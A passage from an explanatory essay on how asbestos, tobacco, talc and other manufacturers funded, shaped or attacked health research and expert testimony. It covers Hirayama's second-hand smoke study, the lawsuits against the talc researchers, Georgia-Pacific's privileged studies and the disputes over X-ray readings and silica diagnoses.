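The amount sold also matters, because the industry sold about 19 tons of chrysotile for every ton of amphibole. The review from 2000 estimated that amphiboles were 10 to 50 times as potent for lung cancer, a much smaller gap than for mesothelioma. If a ton of each fibre exposed people to the same amount of dust, chrysotile would have caused between 28% and 66% of the lung cancers due to asbestos, and about 5% of the mesotheliomas. *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* (LaDou, Castleman and colleagues, 2010) gives yearly totals of 20,000 lung cancers due to asbestos and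 10,000 mesotheliomas for Western Europe, Scandinavia, North America, Japan and Australia. Chrysotile's share would then be roughly 6,000 to 14,000 cancers a year. This estimate is crude, but it uses the ratios the industry favours.

### "Controlled use" and the present rules

The asbestos industry claimed that people could use asbestos safely if they controlled the dust. In the United States, the Asbestos Information Association, which manufacturers founded around 1970, spread this message through the 1970s. It told reporters and regulators that the known victims had breathed the heavy dust of earlier years, and that modern workplaces and finished products posed little danger. In 1973 its executive secretary, Matthew Swetonic, told manufacturers that few people had been paying attention to the bad press. The claim about past dust was partly true, since lower exposure means lower risk. But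 asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so no one could check the claim about modern workplaces until the 1990s or later.

According to *How Canada Changed from Exporting Asbestos to Banning Asbestos* (Ruff, 2017), the Canadian and Quebec governments, the mine owners and the trade unions set up the Asbestos Institute in Montreal in 1984 to find new customers in developing countries. In 2005 it dropped the word "asbestos" from its name and became the Chrysotile Institute. It continued to promote "safe, controlled use", although LaDou and colleagues count 15 reports by Quebec's public health institute showing that Quebec had failed to achieve this. They also cite an American government estimate that, even at the legal limit, a working lifetime of exposure would cause seven deaths from lung cancer and asbestosis per 1,000 workers. That estimate covers asbestos in general, and the figure for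 pure chrysotile may be lower.

The Quebec mines closed after the province cancelled a loan in 2012, and Canada banned asbestos in 2018. The European Union and dozens of other countries have also banned it. Russia, Kazakhstan and China still mine chrysotile, and exporting countries and their allies have repeatedly blocked its listing under the Rotterdam Convention. A listing would require exporters to get an importing country's informed consent, but would not prohibit the trade.

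The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, largely because the EPA had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail. The judges did not find that asbestos was safe. Congress removed the requirement to show this in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos the country still imported. The ban on asbestos brake parts took effect within months, while some chlorine plants got up to twelve years to replace their asbestos filters.

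Industry groups challenged the rule, and the Fifth Circuit heard the case on June 1, 2026. The EPA has separately considered the asbestos already in buildings, and it took comments until September 23. Schachtman and a colleague urged it to assess each type of fibre on its own. They argue that a single workplace limit is too strict for chrysotile and far too lax for crocidolite. The point about crocidolite deserves more attention than supporters of a ban usually give it, because if the potency ratios are even roughly right, people who remove old amphibole insulation need much better protection than the present limit gives them, whatever the agency decides about chrysotile.

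## Attacks on researchers who found harm

Each new finding of harm made it harder for companies to say that harm was "not proven." Sometimes they attacked the researcher who had published the finding instead of answering with evidence.

A company has as much right as anyone to criticize a study for being too small or counting the wrong thing. An attack is different because it hurts or silences the researcher whether or not the study is right. Attacks can include secretly paying critics, complaining to the researcher's employer, demanding records, suing, or questioning the researcher's credentials and motives.

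Most of these actions also have honest uses. In Tortini's *David Rosner RIP* (2026), the defence lawyer Schachtman recalls that he once subpoenaed the data behind a study of parkinsonism in welders, on behalf of companies that made welding rods. Outside experts found serious flaws in the paper, and the plaintiffs' expert stopped relying on it. Schachtman is describing his own victory, but demanding the data is a way to test a study. In litigation over vinyl chloride, defence lawyers demanded the comments that scholars had made when reviewing a critical history of the industry before publication. Those comments could show at most what the reviewers thought of the book, and the demand gave scholars a reason to refuse such work in future.

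Questions about funding also vary in how much they matter. *The Lancet* recently retracted an unsigned 1977 commentary that argued against compulsory testing of cosmetic talc for asbestos, because of undisclosed industry ties (Retraction Watch, *The Lancet retracts half-century-old unsigned commentary on talc for undisclosed industry ties*). The historians who pushed for the retraction had testified for plaintiffs, but they gave readers relevant information that the journal had not. By contrast, the Quebec asbestos lobby made attacks that had no bearing on what asbestos does to lungs. It claimed that its opponents were paid by hidden interests and called government health scientists "a little band of Taliban", according to Ruff, who campaigned against it.

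An outsider can rarely see a company's motives but can usually answer these questions:

1. Would the objection matter if somebody else had done the study? A miscounted death would matter, but a missing diploma usually would not.
2. Can the researcher reply to the same audience? A letter to a journal allows this, while an advertisement or a private complaint to an employer does not.
3. Have the critics disclosed who paid them and who set their task?
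4. What would satisfy the company? If it wants an accurate record, then data, a reanalysis or a correction should be enough.
5. Does the company hold favourable studies to the same standard?

### Hirayama's study of Japanese wives

Takeshi Hirayama used a health survey that began in 1965 in six Japanese prefectures. From 1966 to 1979, he followed 91,540 non-smoking married women aged 40 or over, grouped by their husbands' smoking habits. Of these women, 174 died of lung cancer.

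| Husband's smoking | Wives | Lung cancer deaths | Relative risk, adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 21,895 | 32 | 1.00 |
| Had stopped, or smoked up to 19 cigarettes a day | 44,184 | 86 | 1.61 |
| Smoked 20 or more a day | 25,461 | 56 | 2.08 |

The husbands' smoking made no difference to the wives' risk of dying of stomach or cervical cancer. This counted against the idea that smokers' households were simply poorer or less healthy in general.

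Scientists had legitimate reasons to doubt Hirayama's findings in 1981. His paper was short and left out details that other epidemiologists needed. An American Cancer Society study published the same year found a much smaller increase in risk, which could have been due to chance.

The alleged error concerned the adjustment for age. Without that adjustment, the wives of heavy smokers had only about 1.5 times the death rate of the wives of non-smokers, presumably because heavy smokers and their wives were younger. Hirayama therefore compared women within age groups and combined the comparisons into a single test of whether chance could explain the result. Nathan Mantel, an American statistician who had helped invent the usual method for doing this, argued in a critique for the tobacco industry that Hirayama had misapplied it. Yano reports in *Japanese spousal smoking study revisited* that recalculations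 from fuller figures, which Hirayama had published in a Japanese journal, confirmed his analysis.

Although the industry had commissioned Mantel's critique, it was ordinary scientific criticism because it concerned a calculation that anyone with the figures could check. The companies then used it in a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign that reached an estimated 80% of Americans, as Ong and Glantz recount in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time*. Hirayama could not reply to the readers of those advertisements. The *British Medical Journal*'s editors eventually took the unusual step of printing the criticisms, which Mantel had addressed to the Tobacco Institute, so that Hirayama could answer them in print. In Australia, a consumer federation sued over a similar advertisement, and the court found the advertisement false and misleading.

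The industry's consultants privately thought that Hirayama was right. A Brown & Williamson memorandum of July 1981 records their view, along with the opinion that the Tobacco Institute attacked his paper knowing it was correct. The memorandum is good evidence of what the consultants thought, but weaker evidence of what the institute knew, which it reports second-hand.

### The study the industry arranged

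In the early 1990s the industry tried to explain Hirayama's result differently, by suggesting that some Japanese wives who smoked might have hidden it from interviewers. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so these women would have been more likely to have husbands who smoked, and their lung cancers would have made second-hand smoke look dangerous. This was a reasonable hypothesis, and the American Cancer Society researcher had raised it too.

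Eiji Yano, a professor of public health in Tokyo, says that Christopher Proctor, a scientist at the industry's law firm Covington & Burling, invited him to test it in 1991. Yano knew that tobacco companies were paying, and Proctor assured him that they would respect the findings. Interviewers questioned about 200 wives each in Osaka and Shizuoka, collected urine samples and repeated the interviews the next year. In Osaka, 100 non-smoking wives also wore nicotine monitors for a week. A laboratory at R.J. Reynolds tested the samples for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine.

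The urine tests suggested that 28 of the 318 women who said they did not smoke (8.8%) were smokers. Peter Lee, a longtime industry consultant, made this the main finding of the published paper. He left out that the same test had classified 8 of the 78 admitted smokers (10.3%) as non-smokers. Few women would pretend to smoke, so the test was probably unreliable. Its results also did not match the nicotine monitors or the cotinine in the women's saliva, while the women's answers were largely consistent from one year to the next.

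Even the 8.8% figure would not explain Hirayama's result. The formula that Cornfield used for a hidden gene also works for hidden smoking. About 80% of the wives who admitted having smoked had husbands who smoked, compared with 51% of those who said they never had. If the 28 suspected smokers resembled the women who admitted it, about 13% of the supposed non-smokers married to smokers were secretly smoking, and about 4% of the others. Suppose that smoking quadruples a woman's risk of lung cancer and second-hand smoke does nothing. The wives of smokers would then appear to have

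(1 + 0.13 × 3) / (1 + 0.04 × 3) ≈ 1.24

times the risk of other wives. Hirayama found 2.08 times the risk for the wives of heavy smokers.

Yano and his colleagues also checked whether smokers' wives differed in diet and lifestyle. They found a significant difference on only 3 of 54 questions, about as many as chance would produce. This result removed another of the industry's explanations, and Lee's paper did not report it.

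When Yano objected to Proctor's drafts, Proctor asked six tobacco companies for permission to remove him as an author and have Lee submit the paper. At least two journals rejected it. A third sent it for review to Franz Adlkofer, a senior scientist employed by the German cigarette industry, then published it under Lee's name alone, without Yano's consent.

Hong and Bero (2002) found in tobacco industry documents that the industry had considered several ways to conceal its role in the study, including paying for it through the Center for Indoor Air Research. Yano disputes one of their claims, that he proposed the study himself. A tobacco company spokesman told HealthDay that the paper had clearly acknowledged industry funding. If so, readers could learn who sponsored the study, but not that the principal investigator disagreed with its conclusions. Yano also complained that anti-smoking campaigners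 had tried to intimidate researchers, so tobacco companies may not have been alone in putting pressure on scientists.

### Irving Selikoff

Selikoff's most important early study, published in 1964, concerned insulation workers, who handled asbestos only part of the time. He worked with the pathologist Jacob Churg and Cuyler Hammond. From union membership lists in the New York area, they identified 632 men who had entered the trade before 1943, and traced them to the end of 1962. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with an expected 6.6. Four of the 255 deaths from all causes were from mesothelioma, an extraordinary number for such a rare disease.

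Company doctors in Quebec had been misled because they saw only current workers. Selikoff avoided this problem by using the union lists, which no manufacturer could withhold. He publicised the results widely and worked closely with unions, which made him far more troublesome to the industry than an obscure paper would have been.

The pressure on Selikoff began the same year, when lawyers for the Asbestos Textile Institute, a trade association, wrote to the organisers of his New York conference urging caution to avoid what they called misleading news stories. *Shooting the Messenger* (2007), by Jock McCulloch and Geoffrey Tweedale, describes a longer campaign in which the industry and its allies portrayed him as a publicity-seeker who exaggerated the danger and lacked proper qualifications. The accusations continued after his death in 1992. McCulloch and Tweedale admire Selikoff and have criticised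 the industry in print for years, so they are inclined to read his critics harshly.

The dispute over Selikoff's qualifications is a useful case for distinguishing criticism from attack. In 2003 the historian Peter Bartrip questioned Selikoff's account of his training in an article about his "missing medical degrees". If Selikoff misdescribed his training, that is a fair reason to trust him less about his own career, and perhaps as an expert in court. But it could not change the 45 deaths. Hammond, whose credentials nobody questioned, had worked on the figures, and another researcher with the same union lists and death certificates could have repeated the count.

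Bartrip's critics made a similar mistake. According to Tortini, speakers at a 2010 conference kept bringing up the roughly £100,000 that Bartrip had supposedly received for writing a history of the British asbestos company Turner & Newall, but never discussed whether the history was accurate.

Other criticisms of Selikoff's record are fair. In the 1964 study he also reported 29 deaths from cancers of the stomach, colon and rectum, against 9.4 expected, but later research has supported asbestos's link with these cancers much less strongly than its link with lung cancer. Insulators used amosite as well as chrysotile, so their deaths are poor evidence about chrysotile alone. In 1990 he helped to organise a conference on asbestos in buildings. Plaintiffs' money partly paid for it, and many of their experts spoke there. A federal judge hearing a large case about asbestos in schools attended, and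 in 1992 an appeals court ordered him off the case because people could reasonably doubt his impartiality. The conference was a real lapse by the organisers, but it does not cast doubt on the findings about insulation workers' deaths.

### The talc lawsuits

Talc is a soft mineral that can occur in the ground alongside asbestos. Tens of thousands of people have sued Johnson & Johnson (J&J), many of them claiming that its talcum powder contained asbestos and gave them cancer, which the company denies. Juries have reached different conclusions. In 2026 a Minnesota judge refused J&J a new trial after a $65.5 million verdict (Law360, *J&J Can't Get New Trial In $65.5M Minn. Talc Cancer Case*). In Massachusetts, jurors decided that talc had not caused a woman's fatal cancer but that the product should have carried a warning (Fisher (2026), *J&J wins trial over Massachusetts woman's talc lawsuit*).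 Nobody can therefore judge J&J's conduct against a settled answer about whether its powder caused cancer, as one now can with cigarette makers.

In a January 2020 journal issue, Jacqueline Moline, a professor of occupational medicine, published an article on 33 people with mesothelioma. She wrote that none had known exposure to asbestos except through cosmetic talc. Two months later, three pathologists, Theresa Emory, John Maddox and Richard Kradin, described 75 "additional" patients of the same kind. All four doctors often testify for people suing over asbestos, and they had learned of these cases through litigation. Moline disclosed this in her article as a conflict of interest.

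Neither article had a comparison group, so the argument depended on the patients' exposure histories. If a patient had also worked with asbestos, her cancer was poor evidence against talc. The articles did not name the patients, which protected their privacy but kept readers from checking those histories. J&J, however, recognised several of the patients as people who were suing it and knew from their cases that they had other possible exposures, as Hudson (2025) explains on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies.

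The clearest example is Betty Bell, one of the 33 people in Moline's article. She had filed two compensation claims for exposure to asbestos at textile companies and discussed them in a deposition. Castner (2024) recounts in *LTL Management LLC v. Dr. Jacqueline Miriam Moline* that Moline listed that deposition among the materials for a 2016 expert report. According to Columbia Gorge News, J&J says that at least 11 of the 33 had other exposures. This objection would matter regardless of who wrote the article.

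In 2023 a J&J subsidiary sued all four doctors. It asked the court to make three of them retract or correct their study, according to ABI's *Johnson & Johnson Sues Researchers who Linked Talc to Cancer*. Its main claim is now trade libel, which means publishing a damaging falsehood about a product.

Judge Georgette Castner dismissed the case against Moline in June 2024. She drew on earlier rulings that treat a scientific conclusion as closer to opinion than to fact, unless the data behind it are fraudulent. Lawyers on the industry's side had praised this rule when a drug maker lost a case under it (Bexis, 2023). In June 2025, the journal's editors refused to retract Moline's article (Retraction Watch, *Editors won't retract talc and cancer article J&J says is false*, 2025). But in early 2026 Castner reopened the suit, after the company presented new evidence, and let it amend its complaint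 (Mealey's, *New Evidence Revives J&J Spinoff's Trade Libel Suit Against Talc Study Author*, 2026). Moline filed a counterclaim in April, accusing J&J of using frivolous lawsuits to silence medical researchers (Bloomberg Law, *Cancer Study Doctor Says J&J Libel Suit Is Meant to Intimidate*, 2026).

The three pathologists won their case on August 19, 2026. In *Pecos River Talc LLC v. Theresa Swain Emory, et al* (2026), Judge Jamar Walker of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia held that the company needed clear and convincing evidence that the pathologists had known their statements were false or had seriously doubted them, so proving carelessness would not be enough.

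They had made mistakes. Eight of the 75 patients had already appeared in Moline's article, and the authors later concluded that three should not have been in the study. But their emails show that they had tried to avoid such errors. Emory had compared her table with Moline's, asked both Moline and a law firm about possible duplicates, and removed four patients. Kradin had written that it was essential to exclude anyone with "ANY other known exposures", and they had excluded 65 people.

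The company's best argument was about wording. An internal spreadsheet listed patients with "no other significant exposures", while the table for publication described them as "without other known exposures". Walker accepted that the authors used the two phrases interchangeably, but most readers would not. J&J says that one patient had 60 feet of exposed asbestos pipe in a basement family room. A pathologist might reasonably think that exposure too small to matter, but it was still known. The article should have said how the authors decided which exposures counted, and a correction seems justified even if they acted in good faith.

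Their conduct after publication also gave the company reason for suspicion. When lawyers in another case demanded the file on the 75 patients, Emory told Maddox to "release nothing". In March 2026, according to Law360's *Pecos River Talc LLC v. Emory et al*, Walker ruled that jurors would hear that one of the doctors had deleted emails he was legally obliged to keep. In August he wrote that fear of litigation was an obvious explanation for the authors' conduct after publication, and that this conduct revealed little about what they had believed earlier.

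Walker did not decide whether the disputed statements were legally false or whether talc causes mesothelioma. Pavithran reports in *Three scientists beat J&J lawsuit over research linking talc to cancer* that J&J plans to appeal. J&J's criticism of the articles was largely sound, and it had no easy way to get the patients' identities outside court. But it sued individual doctors who were also witnesses against it in much larger litigation, so the suits could be useful even if it lost them.

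### Why an attack can be more telling than funding

Companies with safe products often fund research too, but they have less reason to attack a researcher than companies with harmful ones. If a study wrongly finds harm, other scientists will probably fail to repeat the result, and the company can speed this up by releasing its own data. If the study is right, further research will make the company's position worse, so it has more to gain by making other scientists reluctant to study the question. The cigarette companies' campaign against Hirayama failed to deter other scientists. The controversy drew in more epidemiologists, who had completed 13 studies of second-hand smoke and lung cancer by 1986.

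This reasoning is weaker when a false finding can survive for years. That is most likely when only the authors can identify the patients, the journal refuses to correct the article, and juries hear about it in the meantime. A wronged company might then demand records, question the authors' honesty and finally sue, much as J&J has done. Such suspicions are sometimes right. Tortini reports that a federal judge found widespread fraud in the diagnoses behind a large group of American silicosis lawsuits.

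The company's earlier response can help distinguish these cases. A wronged company should be able to identify the false statement, show its evidence and accept a correction. The tobacco companies could have sent Mantel's critique to the journal, but they bought advertisements instead.

A lawsuit alone is harder to interpret. The maker of the sweetener Splenda sued Susan Schiffman over her public comments on her research into sucralose, Splenda's main sweetening ingredient. She countersued over the company's online attacks on her scholarship and integrity, according to *TC Heartland LLC v. Susan S. Schiffman* (Eagles, 2026). The company lost its claims in June 2026, as *We need federal anti-SLAPP law* (2026) reports. Its defeat is a reason to doubt that it needed to sue, but only weak evidence that sucralose is harmful.

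Intimidation can work before anyone publishes, so an absence of visible attacks is not reassuring either. In 2008 people tried to hold a meeting in Thetford Mines to found an organisation for asbestos victims. Ruff reports that politicians, union leaders and businessmen held a press conference to warn them that a "special reception committee" would be waiting. The organisers cancelled the meeting and gave up the plan.

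## Research and testimony bought for lawsuits

The doctors whom Johnson & Johnson sued over their talc articles were also paid witnesses against the company. Scientists are often both authors and paid witnesses in American lawsuits over harmful products, because each side finds and pays its own experts. An expert can give the jury an opinion, for instance that asbestos in a building product caused a man's cancer, while an ordinary witness can only describe what she saw or heard.

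The judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert's opinion. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, federal judges have asked whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether the work has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and whether other scientists accept it. New York's courts mainly ask whether other scientists accept the method. A 2023 amendment to the federal rules made explicit that the side offering an expert must show the opinion is probably reliable.

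Lawyers can find a favorable expert without corrupting anyone. If only 10% of qualified scientists honestly hold the view that one side needs, a lawyer who consults 20 qualified scientists has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one who does, and can call that scientist to testify. The rules usually let the lawyer keep the other consultants' opinions confidential. Jurors then see one expert for each side and may well conclude that scientists are evenly divided.

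A published paper is more useful to a lawyer than a private report of the same findings. Publication helps persuade a judge to admit expert testimony, and experts who have never dealt with the sponsor can cite the paper in good faith. When *Daubert* went back to a lower court, the judges there wrote in 1995 that they had more confidence in research done independently of a lawsuit, and that peer review could partly make up for a lack of such research. This was sensible, but it also gave anyone who commissions research for a lawsuit a strong reason to publish it in a journal.

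### Historians for the cigarette companies

The cigarette companies looked for witnesses early, and used some of the CTR's special projects to find them. In 1984 the industry's law firms set up a Special Trial Issues Committee to prepare witnesses on non-medical questions, especially what the public had known about smoking. The committee recruited historians. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* counted forty historians who had testified for the industry by 2010 and three against it.

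The research and testimony that tobacco companies bought for lawsuits supported two claims, which Proctor (2006), in *Everyone knew but no one had proof*, calls "common knowledge" and "open controversy". The first was that Americans had always known cigarettes were dangerous. It answered the charge that the companies had failed to warn smokers, since a manufacturer need not warn people of what they already know. The second was that reasonable scientists still doubted the danger long after the 1950s, which answered the charge that the companies had lied.

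The claim that smokers knew cigarettes caused cancer does not strictly contradict the claim that the question was still open. People often believe things before they are proved, and Americans were calling cigarettes "coffin nails" well before 1950. American courts also let a defendant offer inconsistent defences. But each claim weakens the other. If the evidence was good enough for an ordinary smoker to know that cigarettes caused cancer, companies with their own laboratories could hardly have doubted it honestly. And if the question was open, smokers had heard only an accusation that the manufacturers publicly denied, so they still needed a warning.

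Polls from the time suggest that many smokers had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer but did not believe it. In 1954 about 90% of Americans told Gallup they had heard or read this claim, and historians for the industry cited the poll as evidence of public knowledge. But in a 1966 federal survey, two years after the Surgeon General's report, 45% of smokers said that cigarettes definitely or probably did not cause lung cancer, or that they did not know.

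The historians' evidence was often true but one-sided. In 2002, Birte Pfleger, a graduate student, took a job searching old newspapers for a historian who, without her knowledge, was working for Philip Morris. She told The Nation that she and her colleagues found advertisements that made smoking look glamorous, but that the historian wanted only articles about its dangers. A witness could truthfully tell a jury that such articles existed and leave out the advertisements printed beside them.

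The lawyers were selective about historians too. In 1985 they dropped Robert Sobel, whom they had considered their best-prepared witness, because some of his findings conflicted with their case. He was the only one of their consultants who had published a book on the history of cigarettes. Richard Abrams, a Berkeley historian who was partly sympathetic to the companies, asked to see their archives before agreeing to testify. The lawyers offered to send him only a selection, so he turned them down.

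Most of the historians who testified for the companies had never written about tobacco. Robert Proctor, the first historian to testify against the companies, names several in History News Network's *Should Historians Be Working for the Tobacco Industry?*, including specialists in the Cold War and American foreign relations. Kenneth Ludmerer, a historian of medical education, worked on at least 13 cases and earned more than $500,000. He testified that the industry's law firms had drafted his report for the federal racketeering case to save him time, and that it reflected his views. He wrote in the report that no credible evidence had linked smoking to lung cancer before 1950, overlooking the German studies of the 1930s and 1940s.

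The lawyers' control over what the historians read is a better reason to distrust their testimony than the money. Ludmerer may have been sincere. He told The Nation that he had hoped the industry would lose and had testified to stand up for good history. Another witness, Michael Parrish, had smoked for twenty years before quitting and thought smokers should take more responsibility. Proctor, who testified against the industry, said he had averaged about $40,000 a year over twelve years as an expert witness, nearly as much in total as Ludmerer earned.

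Undisclosed payments are a separate problem because readers of a journal article cannot cross-examine its author. From 1987 to 1993, Philip Morris ran Project Cosmic, which paid historians and scientists around the world. According to Proctor, it led to several publications, none of which acknowledged the company's support. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* traces J. J. Boddewyn's connections to the industry. In a 1989 article, Boddewyn wrote that he was biased because he had been a paid expert witness for the industry. He had not disclosed his industry connections in his 1983 and 1986 reports.

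The common-knowledge argument has worked outside the United States. According to *Epidemiological evidence in law*, South Korea's Supreme Court held that cigarette makers had not failed to warn smokers adequately, because the dangers were already well known.

### Georgia-Pacific's joint compound

Joint compound is a putty that builders spread over the seams between sheets of drywall and then sand smooth. Georgia-Pacific's version contained 2% to 7% chrysotile asbestos until 1977. By 2005 the company faced more than 60,000 claims and nearly $1 billion in liability, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation. Georgia-Pacific paid 18 scientists a total of $6 million for research that led to 13 published articles. The research would pay for itself if it reduced the liability by 1%.

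In August 2005 the company's chief litigation counsel, John Childs, wrote to Stewart Holm, a toxicologist who had worked there since 1992. Childs confirmed that the company had "specially employed" Holm for asbestos litigation and that he would report only to its in-house lawyers for this work. Holm was to mark all his notes as privileged and write no report unless the lawyers asked for one. Holm testified in *Deposition of Stewart E. Holm* (New York County Supreme Court, 2011) that he had never done research on asbestos before.

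Attorney–client privilege keeps communications confidential when a client makes them to get legal advice. By having a scientist work under its lawyers, Georgia-Pacific could argue that the privilege also covered its communications about the science.

Some of the research concerned how much asbestos drywall workers had breathed. Holm said nobody could find usable amounts of the old product, so the consultants made new batches from old recipes. Scientists at Exponent, a consulting firm, reported that an older way of preparing air samples gave much higher fibre counts than a modern one, which implied that studies from the 1970s had overstated the exposure.

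Other experiments tested how the dust affected lungs. David Bernstein, a toxicologist in Switzerland, had rats breathe chrysotile, with or without compound dust, six hours a day for five days. He reported that the exposed rats' lungs looked like those of rats that had breathed clean air. In a later experiment, rats that breathed amosite developed inflamed and scarred lungs, while rats that breathed the re-created compound did not.

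These results fit other evidence that chrysotile leaves the lungs sooner than amphiboles, but they are weak evidence that it does not cause cancer. Holm acknowledged that a two-year inhalation study was the preferred test but, on his lawyer's advice, declined to explain why the company had not done one. Bernstein took the absence of visible damage to mean little or no risk of cancer, but Gardner's mice at Saranac had developed tumours without asbestosis. In earlier experiments on man-made fibres, Bernstein and his colleagues had used chrysotile for comparison because they expected it to do harm, and it gave the rats lung tumours and mesothelioma.

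The New York courts examined eight of the articles. Their disclosures varied a good deal:

| Articles | Published disclosure | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Two on dust from sanding, using compound without asbestos | Georgia-Pacific paid but took no part in the design, analysis or writing | Holm and a company lawyer had gone over the drafts with the authors |
| Three on rats, with Bernstein as lead author | A grant from Georgia-Pacific | Bernstein worked for an hourly fee and had been an expert witness for asbestos defendants |
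| Three on re-creating the compound and measuring dust | Georgia-Pacific was the main funder; two of the three also mention its litigation | Holm was working under the company's lawyers |

Holm testified that he had spent two to three hours discussing the sanding manuscripts in online meetings with their authors, and that his suggestions were basically about clarity. He believed that a company lawyer, Mary McLemore, had held separate meetings with them.

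### What the New York courts decided

Lawyers for people with asbestos disease demanded the files behind the studies, and Georgia-Pacific claimed privilege. The court's special master read the company's correspondence with the outside consultants. She found the edits "ministerial" and saw no attempt to change a result.

In *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litigation*, the trial judge, Heitler (2011), then ruled on Georgia-Pacific's internal communications and the raw data. She found no basis for the plaintiffs' complaints that the company had published only favourable results and should have tested the original compound. She also thought the vague funding disclosures were not enough to suggest fraud. She was more concerned about the lawyer's involvement in two articles whose authors had written that the company took no part in preparing them.

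In June 2013 five appeals judges unanimously upheld her order. Their opinion, by Andrias (2013), in *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litigation*, turned partly on the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not protect communications that further a fraud. The exception has two thresholds:

1. A judge may inspect the documents privately if the known facts would lead a reasonable person to believe, in good faith, that they may contain evidence that the exception applies.
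2. The other side may see them only if there is probable cause to believe that someone committed a fraud or crime and that the communications furthered it.

The judges decided only that the plaintiffs had met the lower threshold. They wrote that the communications "could have been in furtherance of a fraud" and sent them to a judge for inspection. They did not find that Georgia-Pacific had committed fraud or that any of the data were false. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the court had found reason to believe the company had perpetrated a fraudulent scheme, which goes further than the opinion.

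The judges also ordered Georgia-Pacific to give the plaintiffs the raw data and other materials behind the studies it had published or was going to publish. The company had said it planned to use the results in court, and Andrias wrote that it could not do so while using privilege to protect the data from scrutiny. For the time being, it could still withhold its lawyers' and consultants' notes, comments and opinions.

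Georgia-Pacific called the fraud allegations baseless. Its lawyers argued that no rule stops a lawyer from commenting on her consultants' research, that the company had disclosed its role, and that scientists it had not chosen had peer-reviewed the studies. The general point is fair, and a company facing thousands of claims is entitled to investigate its old product. But Georgia-Pacific had not disclosed its full role, and a peer reviewer who read that the company had no part in writing a paper would have had no reason to ask what its lawyer had changed.

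The defence lawyer Schachtman made a better objection in *A Cautionary Tale on How Not to Sponsor a Scientific Study* (Schachtman Law, 2013). He complained that the judges never made clear what the fraud was, noted that thin disclosures are common in scientific journals, and doubted that joining an online meeting amounts to preparing a manuscript. The last argument is hard to accept, because the people in the meeting spent hours going through the draft. Yet Schachtman supported the order to release the data, and thought litigants should be able to see the data behind any published study, whoever did it.

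The chief editor of a journal that had published two of the Exponent articles took a similar position, writing that the revelations did not prove the data fraudulent or the conclusions unjustified but did challenge the principle of open inquiry. By late 2013, Georgia-Pacific had not used any of the articles in the New York cases.

The crime-fraud exception had a greater effect in the tobacco litigation. Minnesota's suit was settled in 1998, shortly after a judge ordered the companies to release about 40,000 documents they had claimed were privileged.

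### Brake dust

Exponent had also worked for car makers. Brake linings contained chrysotile for much of the twentieth century, and people who developed mesothelioma after working on brakes sued the manufacturers. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Exponent's scientists argued that grinding or otherwise handling brakes could not release enough asbestos dust to cause disease.

There is a reasonable case for this. Heat from braking turns most of the chrysotile in worn linings into a non-fibrous mineral. Most studies of mechanics have found no clear excess of mesothelioma. The consultants' reviews also drew partly on data that other researchers had collected for their own purposes.

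But a mechanic who ground new linings to fit breathed fibres that had never been heated, and many mechanics seldom worked on brakes at all. Suppose that one mechanic in five did work that tripled his risk. Mechanics as a group would then have

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

times the normal risk, and a small study of such a rare disease would probably miss the difference. The studies are therefore good evidence against a large danger to the whole trade. They say much less about one man who ground linings every day for twenty years, and he is the kind of person who sues.

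### X-rays for claimants

Lawyers for sick workers also have a financial reason to find favourable experts. They often supported an asbestosis claim with a chest X-ray read by a "B reader", a doctor who has passed a federal examination in classifying the marks that dust leaves on the lungs.

In 2004 Joseph Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins published a comparison based on 492 X-rays that claimants' lawyers had used in lawsuits. The lawyers' readers had reported possible asbestos damage in 95.9% of them, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004). Six independent readers found abnormalities in 4.5%. Gitlin's team concluded that the gap was too large to be ordinary disagreement between readers.

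AuntMinnie's *The back story on asbestos x-ray B readers* reports that one of the people behind the study was David Setter, a Denver lawyer who defended asbestos companies and had noticed the same readers turning up repeatedly. His involvement does not change what the six readers saw, but it is a reason to check how the researchers obtained the films.

The lawyers had chosen the first readers and used the films based on those readers' conclusions, as Gitlin and his colleagues explained in AuntMinnie's *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony*. Films that a reader called normal would seldom have become evidence. Suppose lawyers screen 10,000 healthy workers and an honest reader mistakenly sees damage in 5% of the films. The lawyers keep only those 500 films, so the first reader has called every remaining film abnormal. A second reader who makes unrelated mistakes at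 the same rate will call about 25 of the 500 abnormal.

The example produces almost exactly Gitlin's result without anyone lying. In practice, a shadow that misleads one reader will often mislead another, so honest mistakes should leave a smaller gap than the one in the example. Knowing how many films the lawyers' readers had called normal would help to settle whether honest mistakes explain the result. Whatever the explanation, if the independent readers were right, most of these X-rays did not show what the claimants' experts reported.

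Choosing the reader makes the problem worse. In the US Navy's asbestos screening programme, 33 B readers each reported dust disease in between about 2% and 32% of the films they read. Some of that range may reflect differences between the groups of workers, but a lawyer who knew the readers' habits could send every film to the one who found the most disease. The federal screening programme for coal miners guards against this by requiring at least two readers to agree (Attfield and Petsonk, 2004). In the example above, that rule would reduce the 500 false diagnoses to about 25.

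### The silica ruling

A year later, in *In re Silica Products Liability Litigation*, Judge Janis Graham Jack reviewed the diagnoses behind about 10,000 silicosis claims. A dozen doctors had made most of the diagnoses, often for screening companies that worked with claimants' lawyers. At one of those companies, about 60% of the people claiming silicosis had earlier claimed asbestosis, though people rarely have both diseases. Some doctors had diagnosed the same person with asbestosis for one lawsuit and silicosis for another.

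Jack concluded that the diagnoses had been "manufactured for money" and that the lawyers, doctors and screening companies had all willingly taken part. She reached this finding after hearing the doctors testify, and it was much stronger than anything the New York judges wrote about Georgia-Pacific. She lacked jurisdiction over most of the cases and returned them to state courts, so she did not decide which claimants were ill. Some may well have had silicosis, which the false diagnoses would have made harder to prove.

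### Studies that claimants' lawyers paid for

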